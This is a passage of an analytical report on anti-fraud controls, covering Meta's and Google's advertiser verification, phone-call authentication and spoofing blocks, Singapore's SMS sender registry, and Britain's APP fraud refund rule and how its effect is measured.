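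Scammers may also have found other ways to reach people. Yang (2025), writing on the technology site Mashdigi, reported warnings that scam groups in Taiwan were turning to private messages, posing as acquaintances. Advertiser verification does not block scams in messages, free listings and other unpaid content. Meta's staff estimated in 2024 that users worldwide met 22 billion of these scam attempts a day, compared with 15 billion views of high-risk scam advertisements.

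### How the auction moved scams to other countries

In the clearest case of displacement, spending on scam advertisements shifted to other countries without any decision by the scammers. Suppose a gang pays $1,000 a day to advertise a fake exchange in Taiwan, Canada and Brazil. When Taiwan requires verification and the gang does not comply, Meta stops showing the advertisement there but keeps the campaign running. Its software then spends the whole $1,000 in Canada and Brazil.

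Meta found this effect in experiments after Taiwan changed its rules. According to a March 2025 document, revenue from the blocked advertisements had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move too. When Horwitz tested Meta's system, it would not let him target Taiwan or Singapore without verification, but it accepted the same advertisements for the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

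The documents that Reuters describes do not include a figure for how much scam advertising spending moved elsewhere, although Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. If verification cut scam advertising in Taiwan by 29% and half of the blocked spending went elsewhere, the net reduction would be 14.5% of Taiwan's original total. If three-quarters went elsewhere, the net reduction would be about 7%.

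A dollar of advertising doesn't do the same harm everywhere, though these sums assume it does. A fake endorsement by a Taiwanese banker would attract few people in Brazil, so the most local scams may not have moved at all. But Meta's tools suggested that Horwitz would pay less for views in India and Brazil, so scammers might reach more people there with the same spending, though those people might have less money to lose.

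Meta's staff concluded that verification would mostly move scams elsewhere unless the company enforced it everywhere. They also expected the redirected advertisements to provoke regulators in the countries that received them, which could eventually lead to wider enforcement.

So far Meta has mostly expanded its checks by country and type of advertiser. In October 2025 it announced checks on riskier advertisers whose campaigns reach Thailand, including global campaigns (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). Such a rule would protect people elsewhere if an advertiser who failed the check lost the entire campaign, but if the advertiser lost only the Thai audience, the auction could shift the rest of the budget to other countries, as it did in Taiwan's case.

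### What universal verification would cost Meta

Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be as much as $7.9 billion a year. They thought Meta could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks, so the obstacle was mainly financial.

In late 2024 Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam advertisements. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk, such as those that impersonated a public figure or brand, so paying the fines cost less than preventing the advertisements. Liability for victims' losses would narrow that gap. Another internal analysis estimated that possible European and British rules making Meta liable could cost it up to $9.3 billion, close to the $9.9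 billion that verification might cost in its first year. All of these are upper estimates, and Meta would still face some liability for scams by verified advertisers.

Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Its staff wrote a "playbook" for delaying such laws, which began with offering regulators a voluntary scheme and asking for time to see whether it worked. For the first half of 2025, one document limited the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to actions costing no more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

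Meta also disputes the scale of the problem suggested by the documents. The best-known projection is that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he gave no corrected number. The 10% includes banned goods, though people often describe it as revenue from scams alone. A narrower internal estimate, for scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud, was about $7 billion a year, or roughly 4% of revenue.

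Stone also said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other, more effective tools. Taiwan's results support him, since a 29% fall is modest beside the 96% fall that followed the full set of measures. His point is less convincing as a reason to delay verification, because 29% of a market's scam advertising can still be a great deal of fraud.

Meta's other main argument is that user reports of scam advertisements fell by more than half in just over a year. This is encouraging, but users report only the scams they notice, and they may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers messaging users. Those reports concerned messages rather than advertisements, but people who had reported messages without success had little reason to report advertisements.

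### Google's verification and checks on financial firms

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. In Australia, verified advertisers placed 98% of the Google advertisements people saw in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

Google still has many scammers to deal with. Its *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 602 million advertisements removed for breaking the rules most closely associated with scams, and 4 million accounts suspended for scam-related activity. It says Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements and credits AI review with stopping over 99% of them before anyone saw them. Up to 83 million may still have reached someone, and the percentage excludes any that Google never caught.

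Removal totals are also a poor way to compare companies, because a higher total can mean either better detection or more scams. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* concluded that Meta was performing worse than Google because Meta removed 134 million scam advertisements in 2025, while Google removed 415 million in 2024. The article also noted that no platform publishes how common scams are.

Scammers' opinions are more useful, since they have tried both companies. In April 2025 Meta's staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. The consultants in China heard that Google required thorough identity checks and that Meta enforced its rules inconsistently. Neither finding separates the effect of verification from that of Google's other controls. Some scams may also work less well as search advertisements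 than as videos in someone's feed.

In some places, Google also checks whether a regulator has authorized financial advertisers to sell investments. In Taiwan, it has let only authorized firms advertise financial services since 2022, according to MODA. This check is stricter than an ordinary identity check, which only establishes who is paying. A gang can pass an identity check by finding someone with a real passport to open an account, but it would have to impersonate a licensed firm to pass the authorization check.

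That was a year before Taiwan's regulator found 15 times as many suspected scams on Meta as on Google. According to MODA, Google also told the ministry that suspected investment scams on its platform had dropped significantly after it introduced real-name checks. The comparison favors authorization checks, but the two platforms differ in audience and format, and the regulator may have searched one more thoroughly.

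Meta has adopted a similar test in India. Meta's *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India* (2025) required advertisers of securities and investments to show their registration with the Indian regulator. Those exempt from registration could verify their identity or business instead, so falsely claiming an exemption is an obvious tactic for a scammer to try.

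More than half of the bank transfer scams recorded in Britain in 2023 began on Meta's platforms, according to Cavaglieri in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*, an article for Which?, a consumer group. That share includes scams that began with a message or a free listing, which checks on advertisers could not have stopped. But paid advertisements can spread an AI-made scam cheaply. Cavaglieri cites research on a campaign that used deepfakes of the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to promote a fake investment. The scammers spent just over £21,000 on more than 250 advertisements in a month, or about £84 each.

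Strict checks can make honest advertisers wait for approval or lose their accounts by mistake. Google says its AI systems reduced wrongful suspensions by 80% in 2025, but does not say how many remained. If review is becoming more accurate, networks can ban advertisers at a lower level of suspicion than Meta's 95% threshold without harming more honest businesses.

### Meta's 2026 target and the European Union's case

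In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the checks would cover the riskiest categories but not low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. The plan goes well beyond Meta's earlier policy of waiting for laws to require verification. Because it is not limited to particular countries, it could also reduce rerouting.

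A target based on revenue can still leave many scammers unverified. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, so the 10% outside the target would be about $20 billion. That is almost three times the $7 billion it was earning from high-risk scam advertisements in 2024. How many scammers remain unverified depends on how Meta defines "verified" and how well it identifies low-risk businesses, since a scammer can pose as one, such as an ice cream shop. In 2024 Meta's staff saw an advantage in acting before governments did, because Meta could then choose the definition itself.

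The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and deception, found that ads for fake concealed-carry gun permits were still reaching millions of people on Meta that autumn. Many of the ads targeted older people and veterans, and used AI-generated content to deceive them (*Grandma got her gun*, 2026).

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements that people in the EU saw billions of times. The Commission criticized Meta for not properly assessing known tactics, including AI-made videos and images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment.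 It also found that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts posting scams in bulk and had given users inadequate tools to report them. The finding about reporting tools is another reason to be cautious about the fall in user reports.

The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind the advertisements it runs, and suggests verifying advertisers as one way to do so. It also suggests that Meta and banks exchange warnings, which could connect a suspicious advertisement to the account receiving victims' money. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reported that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in a year.

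If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. That maximum is more than the $9.9 billion that Meta's staff thought universal verification might cost in its first year, and 12 times the fines they had expected in 2024. Verification across all 27 EU countries would also leave far fewer places where blocked campaigns could be shown instead than Taiwan's rules did, although they could still be shown in Brazil or the United States.

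## Phone carriers: caller authentication, sender registries and blocking

A scammer who can't get an advertisement approved can phone or text people instead. Scams that start this way are less common than those that start online, but the losses tend to be larger. In Britain, APP fraud involving telecoms services made up 17% of cases in 2025 and 28% of the money lost, or about £160 million, according to industry figures in *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) by Ofcom, which regulates British carriers. These figures, like most of those below, cover scams made with and without AI.

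Many scammers *spoof* their calls, meaning they display a number that isn't theirs. They can do this because the phone network's designers assumed that carriers would trust one another and did not build in a check on the caller's number. Spoofing is separate from voice cloning, but it can make a cloned voice more convincing, as when a call from a fake grandson shows the real grandson's number.

### How American carriers sign a call

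Since June 30, 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required American carriers to sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, though it exempted some carriers at first. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the steps. The carrier where a call starts creates a short digital record containing the caller's number, the carrier's own name and a grade of A, B or C. It signs the record with a secret key and sends it with the call. The receiving carrier uses a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it. It can use the result to decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

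The grade, called an *attestation*, indicates how much the signing carrier knows about its customer. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives the share of calls at each grade and how many were *robocalls*, which use an automatic dialer or play a recorded or artificial voice. TransNexus sells software for signing and screening calls, and its figures come from hundreds of carriers that use the software.

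| Grade | What the signing carrier vouches for | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has the right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the number is theirs | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Even an A-level attestation is only a carrier's assurance about its own customer, and it doesn't cover what the caller plans to say. A gang can set up a company, rent a real number, legitimately receive an A and then impersonate a bank in an AI-generated voice. Investigators can still use the signature to identify which carrier to ask about the caller.

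The grades are a weak guide to which calls to block. A call graded C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A, but a carrier that blocked every C call would block about 12 other calls for each robocall. It would also miss many robocalls, because A calls are so common that they included almost as many robocalls as C calls.

### Robocalls since signing became compulsory

Americans received an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in 2025, a six-year high, according to consumer-group figures cited in *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026). Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud that year. There might have been even more calls without call signing, but the totals don't show a large net reduction.

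Altwlkany and colleagues also monitored more than 100,000 unused phone numbers around the world for parts of 2025 and early 2026. Available American numbers received an average of 693 suspected robocalls each, compared with about four elsewhere. Compulsory signing has therefore not made the United States an unattractive target. The difference doesn't show that signing works worse than other countries' methods, because robocallers may prefer American targets for many reasons.

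Many calls still arrive unsigned. Older equipment can't carry the digital signature, so it may be lost on the way. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) cites figures showing that carriers signed nearly 70% of outgoing internet-based calls, but only 15% to 24% of calls arrived with a valid signature. By August 2026, 54.8% of the calls in TransNexus's data arrived signed, its highest figure so far. Among the largest American carriers, the share was 85% in 2025, according to TNS, another company that sells call-screening services.

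Carriers also vouch for callers they should not trust. An industry group traces suspected illegal calls back from carrier to carrier, and TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the originating carrier had signed the call in 65% of that year's traces. In about 75 traces, a carrier had given an A to a call from a spoofed number. In about 1,000, the A or B came from a later carrier that was unlikely to know the caller. The group investigates only suspicious calls, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often carriers misuse grades overall.

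Scammers appear to have changed how they enter the American phone network. About half of the group's traces ended abroad in 2020, but fewer than 10% did in 2025. Scammers may have switched from foreign carriers to domestic ones, or foreign carriers may have started posing as American, which the group might miss because it relies on what carriers report about themselves. Each month, the traces included at least 30 carriers the group had not seen before, some of which had registered with the FCC under stolen identities.

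Most illegal calls seem to pass through a few companies. ZipDX, a conference-calling company, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analyzed. Carriers may accept calls only from companies listed in an FCC database, which has more than 11,000 entries, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Removing the worst 25 from it could therefore cut illegal calls sharply, at least until their customers found other carriers or their owners registered new companies.

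Carriers earn more when they carry more calls, so they have a financial reason not to look too closely at them. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other companies kept accepting one carrier's scam calls even after repeated traces had identified that carrier. Carriers are also rarely expelled from the signing system. Its governing body, STI-GA, reviewed carriers that the FCC had removed from its database. According to the *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), STI-GA identified 52 for possible removal from the system but removed only a few. Some carriers may have had a second, valid database entry under the name of an owner or affiliate.

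In May 2026, the FCC proposed that every carrier verify the owners, address and legal record of any company whose calls it accepts, and that it cut off likely sources of illegal calls. It also proposed stricter conditions for giving a call an A, the highest level of caller authentication. In July, it proposed measures to stop expelled carriers from registering again.

### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

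In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The next month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts robocalls, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent in advance.

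The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully. Lingo had given the calls an A-level attestation, although the displayed number belonged to a former state party official who had nothing to do with them.

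These penalties concerned an election, and the people responsible were in the United States and easy to identify. A foreign gang that is already committing fraud has little reason to worry about a consent rule. The ruling is more useful against carriers, which have offices, bank accounts and licenses to lose. The FCC drew on the Lingo settlement in its 2026 proposals for checks between carriers.

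### Blocking foreign calls that display domestic numbers

A carrier can stop one kind of spoofing without relying on another carrier to vouch for the call. If a call enters Finland from abroad but displays a Finnish landline number, the number is probably false, because landlines are fixed in place. The carrier that receives the call at the border can block it. Mobile numbers are harder to check because the caller may be a Finn traveling abroad. In Poland, Oman and Saudi Arabia, carriers ask the operator that owns the number whether the phone is currently abroad.

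Blocking stops only calls that use a false domestic number. Scammers can still call from a foreign number, hide their number or obtain a real domestic one.

Finland required carriers to block spoofed landline numbers from July 2022 and spoofed mobile numbers from October 2023. In 2020 and 2021, Finns lost €7.1 million to callers who posed as technical support staff and asked for access to their computers. In 2022 they lost €600 to these scams, according to *Obligations of the Regulation come into effect* (2023) by Traficom, the Finnish regulator. *Scam call and payment fraud prevention*, Elisa and Traficom's joint application for a European crime-prevention award, gives a figure of under €3,000. By either figure, annual losses fell by more than 99.9%.

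This is the strongest result for any carrier control, but the timing makes its cause uncertain. If the figures cover all of 2022, losses had almost stopped before the landline rule took effect in July. Elisa, a Finnish carrier, had begun blocking calls voluntarily in 2021, which may explain the early drop, but something else may also have driven the callers away. Elisa developed the blocking method and Traficom made it compulsory, so both had an interest in a favorable evaluation. They did not compare Finland with another country.

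The callers may also have changed their methods or moved to other countries. Traficom warned in 2023 that scammers could hide their numbers or use foreign ones that resembled those of Finnish authorities. In autumn 2025, it reported calls from people posing as its own security specialists. Finns lost €72.5 million to digital fraud in 2025, more than in 2024, according to Finance Finland's *Total value of attempted digital fraud climbed to 148 million*. Technical support scams had cost about €3.5 million a year, equal to 5% of the 2025 total, so the success against them could easily fail to show in the national figures even if none of the fraud had moved.

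In Britain, scammers seem to have switched from spoofing landline numbers to spoofing mobile ones. BT, the country's largest landline company, stopped up to a million calls a day in its first month of blocking calls from abroad that displayed British landline numbers. It reported very few complaints about calls blocked by mistake. Ofcom tightened its landline guidance in January 2025 but exempted mobile numbers to avoid blocking calls from travelers. Carriers then told Ofcom that scammers might be using mobile numbers instead.

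Ofcom found from mobile operators' records that they received about six times as many calls from abroad displaying British mobile numbers as they could match to customers abroad. Some of the unmatched calls came from legitimate internet-based services, so the number of spoofed calls is unknown. Ofcom thinks it very likely that at least some of the gangs that used to spoof landline numbers have switched to mobile numbers.

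Ofcom expects carriers to hide the number on these calls from July 2027 if they cannot verify it, but the calls will still go through. In Ofcom's survey, 24% of people said they were likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar British mobile number, and 17% said the same of a hidden number. If people behave as they say, hiding the number would cut answered calls by about 29%, far less than blocking would. Some genuine travelers would also appear as unknown callers, and their families might not answer.

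The survey also gives a rough measure of how well Britain's controls work as a whole. Ofcom (2025) reported that, in February 2025, 42% of phone users had received a suspicious call in the previous three months. A year later the figure was 37%.

Italian carriers have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day since November 2025, according to Altwlkany and colleagues. In Sweden, Telia said that blocking spoofed landline numbers would immediately cut the foreign calls it connects by 20%, Commsrisk reported. These figures can't be converted into money saved, because unanswered calls cost robocallers nothing and most answered calls would have failed to scam anyone.

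### Singapore's registry of text-message senders

A business can send text messages under a name instead of a number, and phones group messages with the same name into one conversation. In December 2021, scammers used the name of OCBC, a Singaporean bank, so their messages appeared below the bank's real ones. Hundreds of customers lost more than S$13 million in total.

Singapore set up a registry of sender names in March 2022 and made it compulsory in January 2023. An organization registers its name with a Singapore business number, which a foreign company can get only by opening a local branch or subsidiary. According to the IMDA, Singapore's telecoms regulator, the organization may have to show a trademark or other proof of its right to the name. It must then send its messages through a licensed company that takes part in the registry. At first, carriers replaced any unregistered name with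 the label "Likely-SCAM", and the regulator planned to have them block messages from unregistered names after about six months.

Registration shows that an identifiable organization has claimed a sender name, but not that a message is honest, and it does not affect texts sent from ordinary phone numbers. More than 1,200 organizations had registered by the time the compulsory scheme began, according to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023).

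The evidence usually cited for the registry comes from the period when registration was voluntary. IMDA's *Full SMS Sender ID Registration is to be required by January 2023* (2022) reports that SMS scams fell by 64% from the last quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2022. But their share of all scam reports fell only from 10% in 2021 to 8% in the second quarter of 2022.

The two figures start from different periods. If the total number of scam reports stayed level, SMS scams must have made up about 22% of reports in the last quarter of 2021:

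8% ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 22%

That is more than twice the average for the year, which suggests that the 64% fall began from an exceptional peak, probably because of the attack on OCBC's customers. SMS scams fell by only 20% from the 2021 average if total reports stayed level, and not at all if total reports rose by 25%. The figures would also fit a 55% fall in scams of every kind, but then the decline would not have been specific to SMS.

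The registry may still have helped to end the peak. Singapore's banks may also have helped by no longer putting links in text messages to customers from early 2022. SMS scams made up 10% of reported cases, so no SMS control could have prevented more than that.

### Messaging apps, SIM farms and fake base stations

The compulsory registry seems to have worked better against some scams, until scammers found a way around it. Fake bills in the name of Singapore's Land Transport Authority decreased significantly after the "Likely-SCAM" label was introduced, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams And Usage Of Online Messaging Channels* (2024). They then returned, with at least 17 cases between December 1 and 19, 2024. More than half involved online messaging services such as Apple's iMessage or RCS, a newer alternative to SMS. The registry doesn't cover these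 services, but their messages can appear beside genuine texts. Some scammers renamed a group chat to match a registered sender.

More than half of 17 cases could be as few as nine, but the scam continued. By mid-April 2025 the police had counted 37 cases and losses of S$407,000, according to Mothership's *OneMotoring impersonation scams* (2025). Later that year the government ordered Apple and Google to prevent such spoofing on their messaging services (Truță, *Singapore Tells Apple and Google to Block Fake Messages*, 2025). The order was a response to fake government messages, but scammers could also pose as private companies. In August 2026, police warned of at least 251 cases in six weeks of scammers posing as couriers on iMessage, with losses of more than S$1.2 million (scam.sg, 2026).

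Scammers can also avoid spoofing by using a *SIM farm*, a set of devices holding many SIM cards. Its messages come from real mobile numbers, so a registry of sender names doesn't affect them. A similar device, the SIM box, can turn internet calls from abroad into ordinary domestic mobile calls, which border blocking doesn't catch. TNS (2025) reported that American scammers were using SIM boxes to exploit smaller carriers' older networks, where call signing doesn't work.

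Britain has banned SIM farms. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026) also requires carriers to limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send. The rules require companies that carry business texts to check that a sender's name fits the business, so that a hairdresser can't send messages as a parcel company. British carriers already block about 600 million scam messages a year, yet 40% of mobile users said in early 2026 that they had received a suspicious message in the previous three months.

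Scammers can bypass the carrier with an *SMS blaster*, a portable fake base station. It imitates a phone mast and gets nearby phones to connect over 2G, an old standard that doesn't require the mast to prove its identity. The operator can then send texts under any name, and the carrier can't filter them. In 2025, a London court jailed a man who had driven around the city with one in his car. The operator has to be near the victims and risks arrest, so an SMS blaster is less attractive to a gang abroad than iMessage, which works from anywhere.

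### Detecting scams during a call

If a scammer gets through on a real number, software can still look for signs of fraud in the call itself. Britain's O2 uses AI to flag more than 50 million suspected scam calls a month, according to Altwlkany and colleagues, but the company has not disclosed how the system works. Without a false-alarm rate, it is unclear how many of the flagged calls were actually scams.

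Altwlkany and colleagues describe RoboHalt, an experimental assistant that answers the phone and talks to the caller to find out whether a person is on the line. It was right 88.7% of the time. If RoboHalt were equally accurate on robocalls and other calls, and 3.2% of calls were robocalls, as in TransNexus's August data, then out of 1,000 calls it would stop 28 of the 32 robocalls and 109 of the 968 other calls. That is about four legitimate calls stopped for every robocall.

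RoboHalt also looks for the wrong thing if the scammer is a person, or an AI agent that can hold a conversation. Other tools that listen for signs of synthetic speech, such as unnatural breathing, would miss a human scammer and could flag a legitimate business that uses an AI receptionist. Some researchers instead transcribe the call and look for the language of a scam, which in principle works whether the speaker is human or not. This software has to recognize the scam before the call ends.

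Software that detects scams during a call has to listen to private conversations. Google's version for its Pixel phones analyzes the call on the phone, so the audio never reaches the company. Users have to turn it on, and it beeps to alert the other person. When Google previewed the idea in 2024, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called it dangerous. She warned that phones able to detect scams could later scan for other things, such as people seeking reproductive care or planning to leak information about their employer. Processing calls on the phone keeps conversations from being collected, but it doesn't answer her objection, because a company or government could still change what the software looks for.

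## Bank transfers: making banks pay for their customers' losses

If nobody interrupts the call, the victim's bank has the next chance to stop the scam. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of APP fraud, even though the victims made the payments themselves. The rule gives banks a financial reason to prevent these scams, whether or not the scammers used AI.

### From the victim's account to the mule's

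Suppose a caller with a cloned voice convinces a woman in Leeds that her son has been arrested and needs £6,000 for a lawyer. She enters the account details in her banking app, and her bank checks whether the name she typed matches the name on the account. Its software also estimates the risk from the amount, her past payments and any information the bank has about the receiving account. If the risk looks high, the bank can show a warning in the app or hold the payment while an employee phones her.

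If the payment goes ahead, Britain's Faster Payments system delivers it to the mule account almost instantly. The mule's bank may recognize the signs of a mule account and freeze it. Otherwise the mule sends the money on to another mule, a foreign account or a cryptocurrency exchange.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes how 23 British banks and other payment firms use these controls. The consultancy carried out the study for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the refund rule.

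The hardest part is often persuading the victim that they are being scammed. Fraud staff call this "breaking the spell", and it can take several phone calls, some lasting hours. One large bank spent £3.6 million on more and better-qualified staff for this work. By 2025 it was detecting 53% of the value of attempted scam payments before they went through, a rate 43% higher than in 2021. These figures include only the scams the bank eventually learned about.

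Scams involving small purchases are even harder to prevent, because a single £80 payment to a stranger looks like millions of others. One firm described prevention in such cases as "almost non-existent".

Another bank added a notice to its app showing customers whether they were really on the phone with the bank. The notice and new detection rules contributed to a fall of more than 70% in reported scams by callers posing as the bank. The figure comes from the bank, and scammers may have begun to impersonate someone else. But the notice should work as well against a cloned voice as against a human one, because it relies on the bank's record of its own calls.

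Receiving firms check new customers, monitor incoming payments and trace links between mule accounts. They share little information in real time, so a mule whom one firm blocks can open an account at another, a problem one small firm described to Frontier Economics as "endless". Victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims from receiving firms, so most of the money had already gone.

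### What a payee name check can catch

Britain's largest banks introduced the country's name check, Confirmation of Payee, from 2020, when it covered about 90% of transfers. The PSR extended it to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, and it now covers about 99% of Faster Payments transactions.

The check is most useful when a scammer impersonates someone the victim means to pay. If a fake invoice in a roofing company's name gives a stranger's account number, the app warns that the name doesn't match. The check does much less when the scammer can give the mule's real name, as someone selling a nonexistent sofa can, or a fake investment firm that calls the mule its payments agent. A scammer on the phone can also give the victim a false explanation for a mismatch before the warning appears.

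Frontier Economics did not estimate how much fraud the check prevents. It assumed that most of the effect came before 2023, because the largest banks were already using the check by then. British consumers still lost £485 million to APP fraud in 2022, though losses might have been higher without the check. Losses to invoice scams, which the check targets most directly, have fallen since April 2023, but so have losses to romance scams, which a name check should affect less.

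The later extensions may have mattered more than the national coverage figures suggest, because they reached smaller firms, where a mule could previously receive money without a name check.

### The refund rule of October 2024

Before the rule, a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on their bank. Many large banks had joined a voluntary code, introduced in 2019, under which the victim's bank paid the refund. In 2023 members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while other firms generally refunded 17%. The mule's bank usually paid nothing, although it had opened the account that received the money.

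The mandatory rule took effect on October 7, 2024, and protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. When a customer reports a scam, the customer's bank must notify the receiving firm within two hours. It must normally refund the customer within five business days, or up to 35 if it needs more information. The receiving firm then reimburses that bank for half of the refund.

The victim's bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim, and firms don't have to refund more than £85,000. The PSR first proposed a limit of £415,000. In the rule's first year, only 108 of about 157,000 refundable claims exceeded £85,000. That number may rise, because the largest losses often come from investment scams, which victims are slow to report.

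Firms do not have to refund:

- payments to accounts abroad
- payments to cryptocurrency exchanges
- payments to another account that the victim controls
- transfers between two accounts at the same firm
- payments in a dispute with a genuine seller over the quality or delivery of goods
- payments by a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist

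These exclusions leave out many victims of fake investments. A scammer can tell the victim to open an account at a real cryptocurrency exchange, send money there and then forward it. The rule excludes the bank transfer both because it goes to an exchange and because the account is in the victim's name. Some victims argue that the scammer controlled the account, and firms disagree about what control means. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, has sometimes overturned refusals to reimburse.

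A firm can also reject a claim if the customer reports the scam more than 13 months after the last payment. Refundee, a company that helps victims make claims, found that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. Its clients may be slower to report than most victims, but many of those clients would miss the deadline.

The rule also assumes that the scammer deceived a person. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, discusses who should bear the loss when a scammer tricks an AI agent that makes payments for someone.

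Refunds have increased under the rule. The best-known figure, from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), is that victims got back 88% of their money, but this covers only claims that firms accepted as refundable. Frontier Economics also counted losses that firms had excluded or rejected, and found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they keep records differently and partly because they apply the rules differently. One firm rejected 28% of claims by value because it judged the customer too careless, while most large firms rejected almost none for that reason. The Payment Systems Regulator promised to consult before the end of 2026 on making the treatment of victims more consistent.

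### A 21% fall by payment date and a 19% rise by claim date

Frontier Economics counted losses in the month the victims paid. It compared April to December 2023, before the PSR published the final rule, with the rule's first 12 months. It treated the months in between as a transition, because firms were already preparing. Recent losses would look too low if some victims had yet to report them, so for both periods it counted only scams reported within six months.

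Losses peak every summer, and the 2023 period contained a whole summer but no January, February or March. A simple comparison of averages would therefore have exaggerated the fall. Frontier Economics used a regression to adjust for this:

monthly losses = *α* + *β*₁ (transition) + *β*₂ (after the rule) + adjustments for June to September + error

Here *α* is the average monthly loss in 2023 outside the summer peak, and *β*₂ is the change in monthly losses once the rule was in force. The estimate of *β*₂ was −£6.1 million, a fall of 21%, or £73 million a year. Without the summer adjustments, it would have been −£7.7 million. The estimated monthly fall was £7.0 million when the transition was assumed to start three months earlier, and £5.5 million when it was assumed to start three months later.

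The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but in June 2025 it passed its 2023 peak. Much of the increase came from small purchase scams. Some firms also reported that scammers were asking for several small payments instead of one large one, to avoid setting off alarms.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported a very different trend. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* shows APP losses rising 19%, from £484 million in 2024 to £576 million in 2025. UK Finance dates each loss by when a firm closed the claim. If a victim paid a fake investment firm in March 2024 and the bank closed the claim in October 2025, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, while Frontier Economics places it before the rule. UK Finance also includes payments by businesses and payments abroad, which Frontier's evaluation leaves out.

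Slow investment claims may not explain the whole gap. When Frontier Economics sorted its data by claim date, losses were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures rose by 21% over the same period with investment scams removed. The 20% is partly an estimate, because Frontier Economics had no data for the last three months of 2025. It assumed they would match July to September, which includes part of the summer peak. Romance scams, which are also slow to come to light, may explain some of the remaining gap.

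UK Finance (2026) objected that recording losses by payment date undercounts romance and investment scams. The six-month limit does leave out many of these scams in both periods, so it distorts the comparison only if slow-reported scams followed a different trend from the others. Slow-reported scams made up about 20% of losses in 2023, or roughly £87 million a year. They would have had to grow by more than 80% to cancel out a fall of £73 million.

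A rise of that size is unlikely but possible. PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* reports that investment scam losses in claims closed in the first half of 2025 rose 55% from a year earlier to £97.7 million. The evaluation is therefore least certain about investment scams, the type of fraud with the largest AI-related losses in the FBI's figures.

Losses by claim date have kept rising, reaching £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Some of those claims probably still concern payments made before October 2024. If losses keep rising through 2027, old payments will no longer plausibly explain the increase.

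### Evidence that the rule caused the fall

The rule applied to every firm on the same day, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group to compare them with. But the rule exposed some firms to far larger costs than others. Of two equally large firms, one might receive £4 million a year in scam payments and the other £100,000. Before the rule, neither had to refund any of it. Afterwards, if every payment qualified, the first would owe £2 million a year and the second £50,000. If the prospect of paying refunds leads firms to act, the first firm should improve more.

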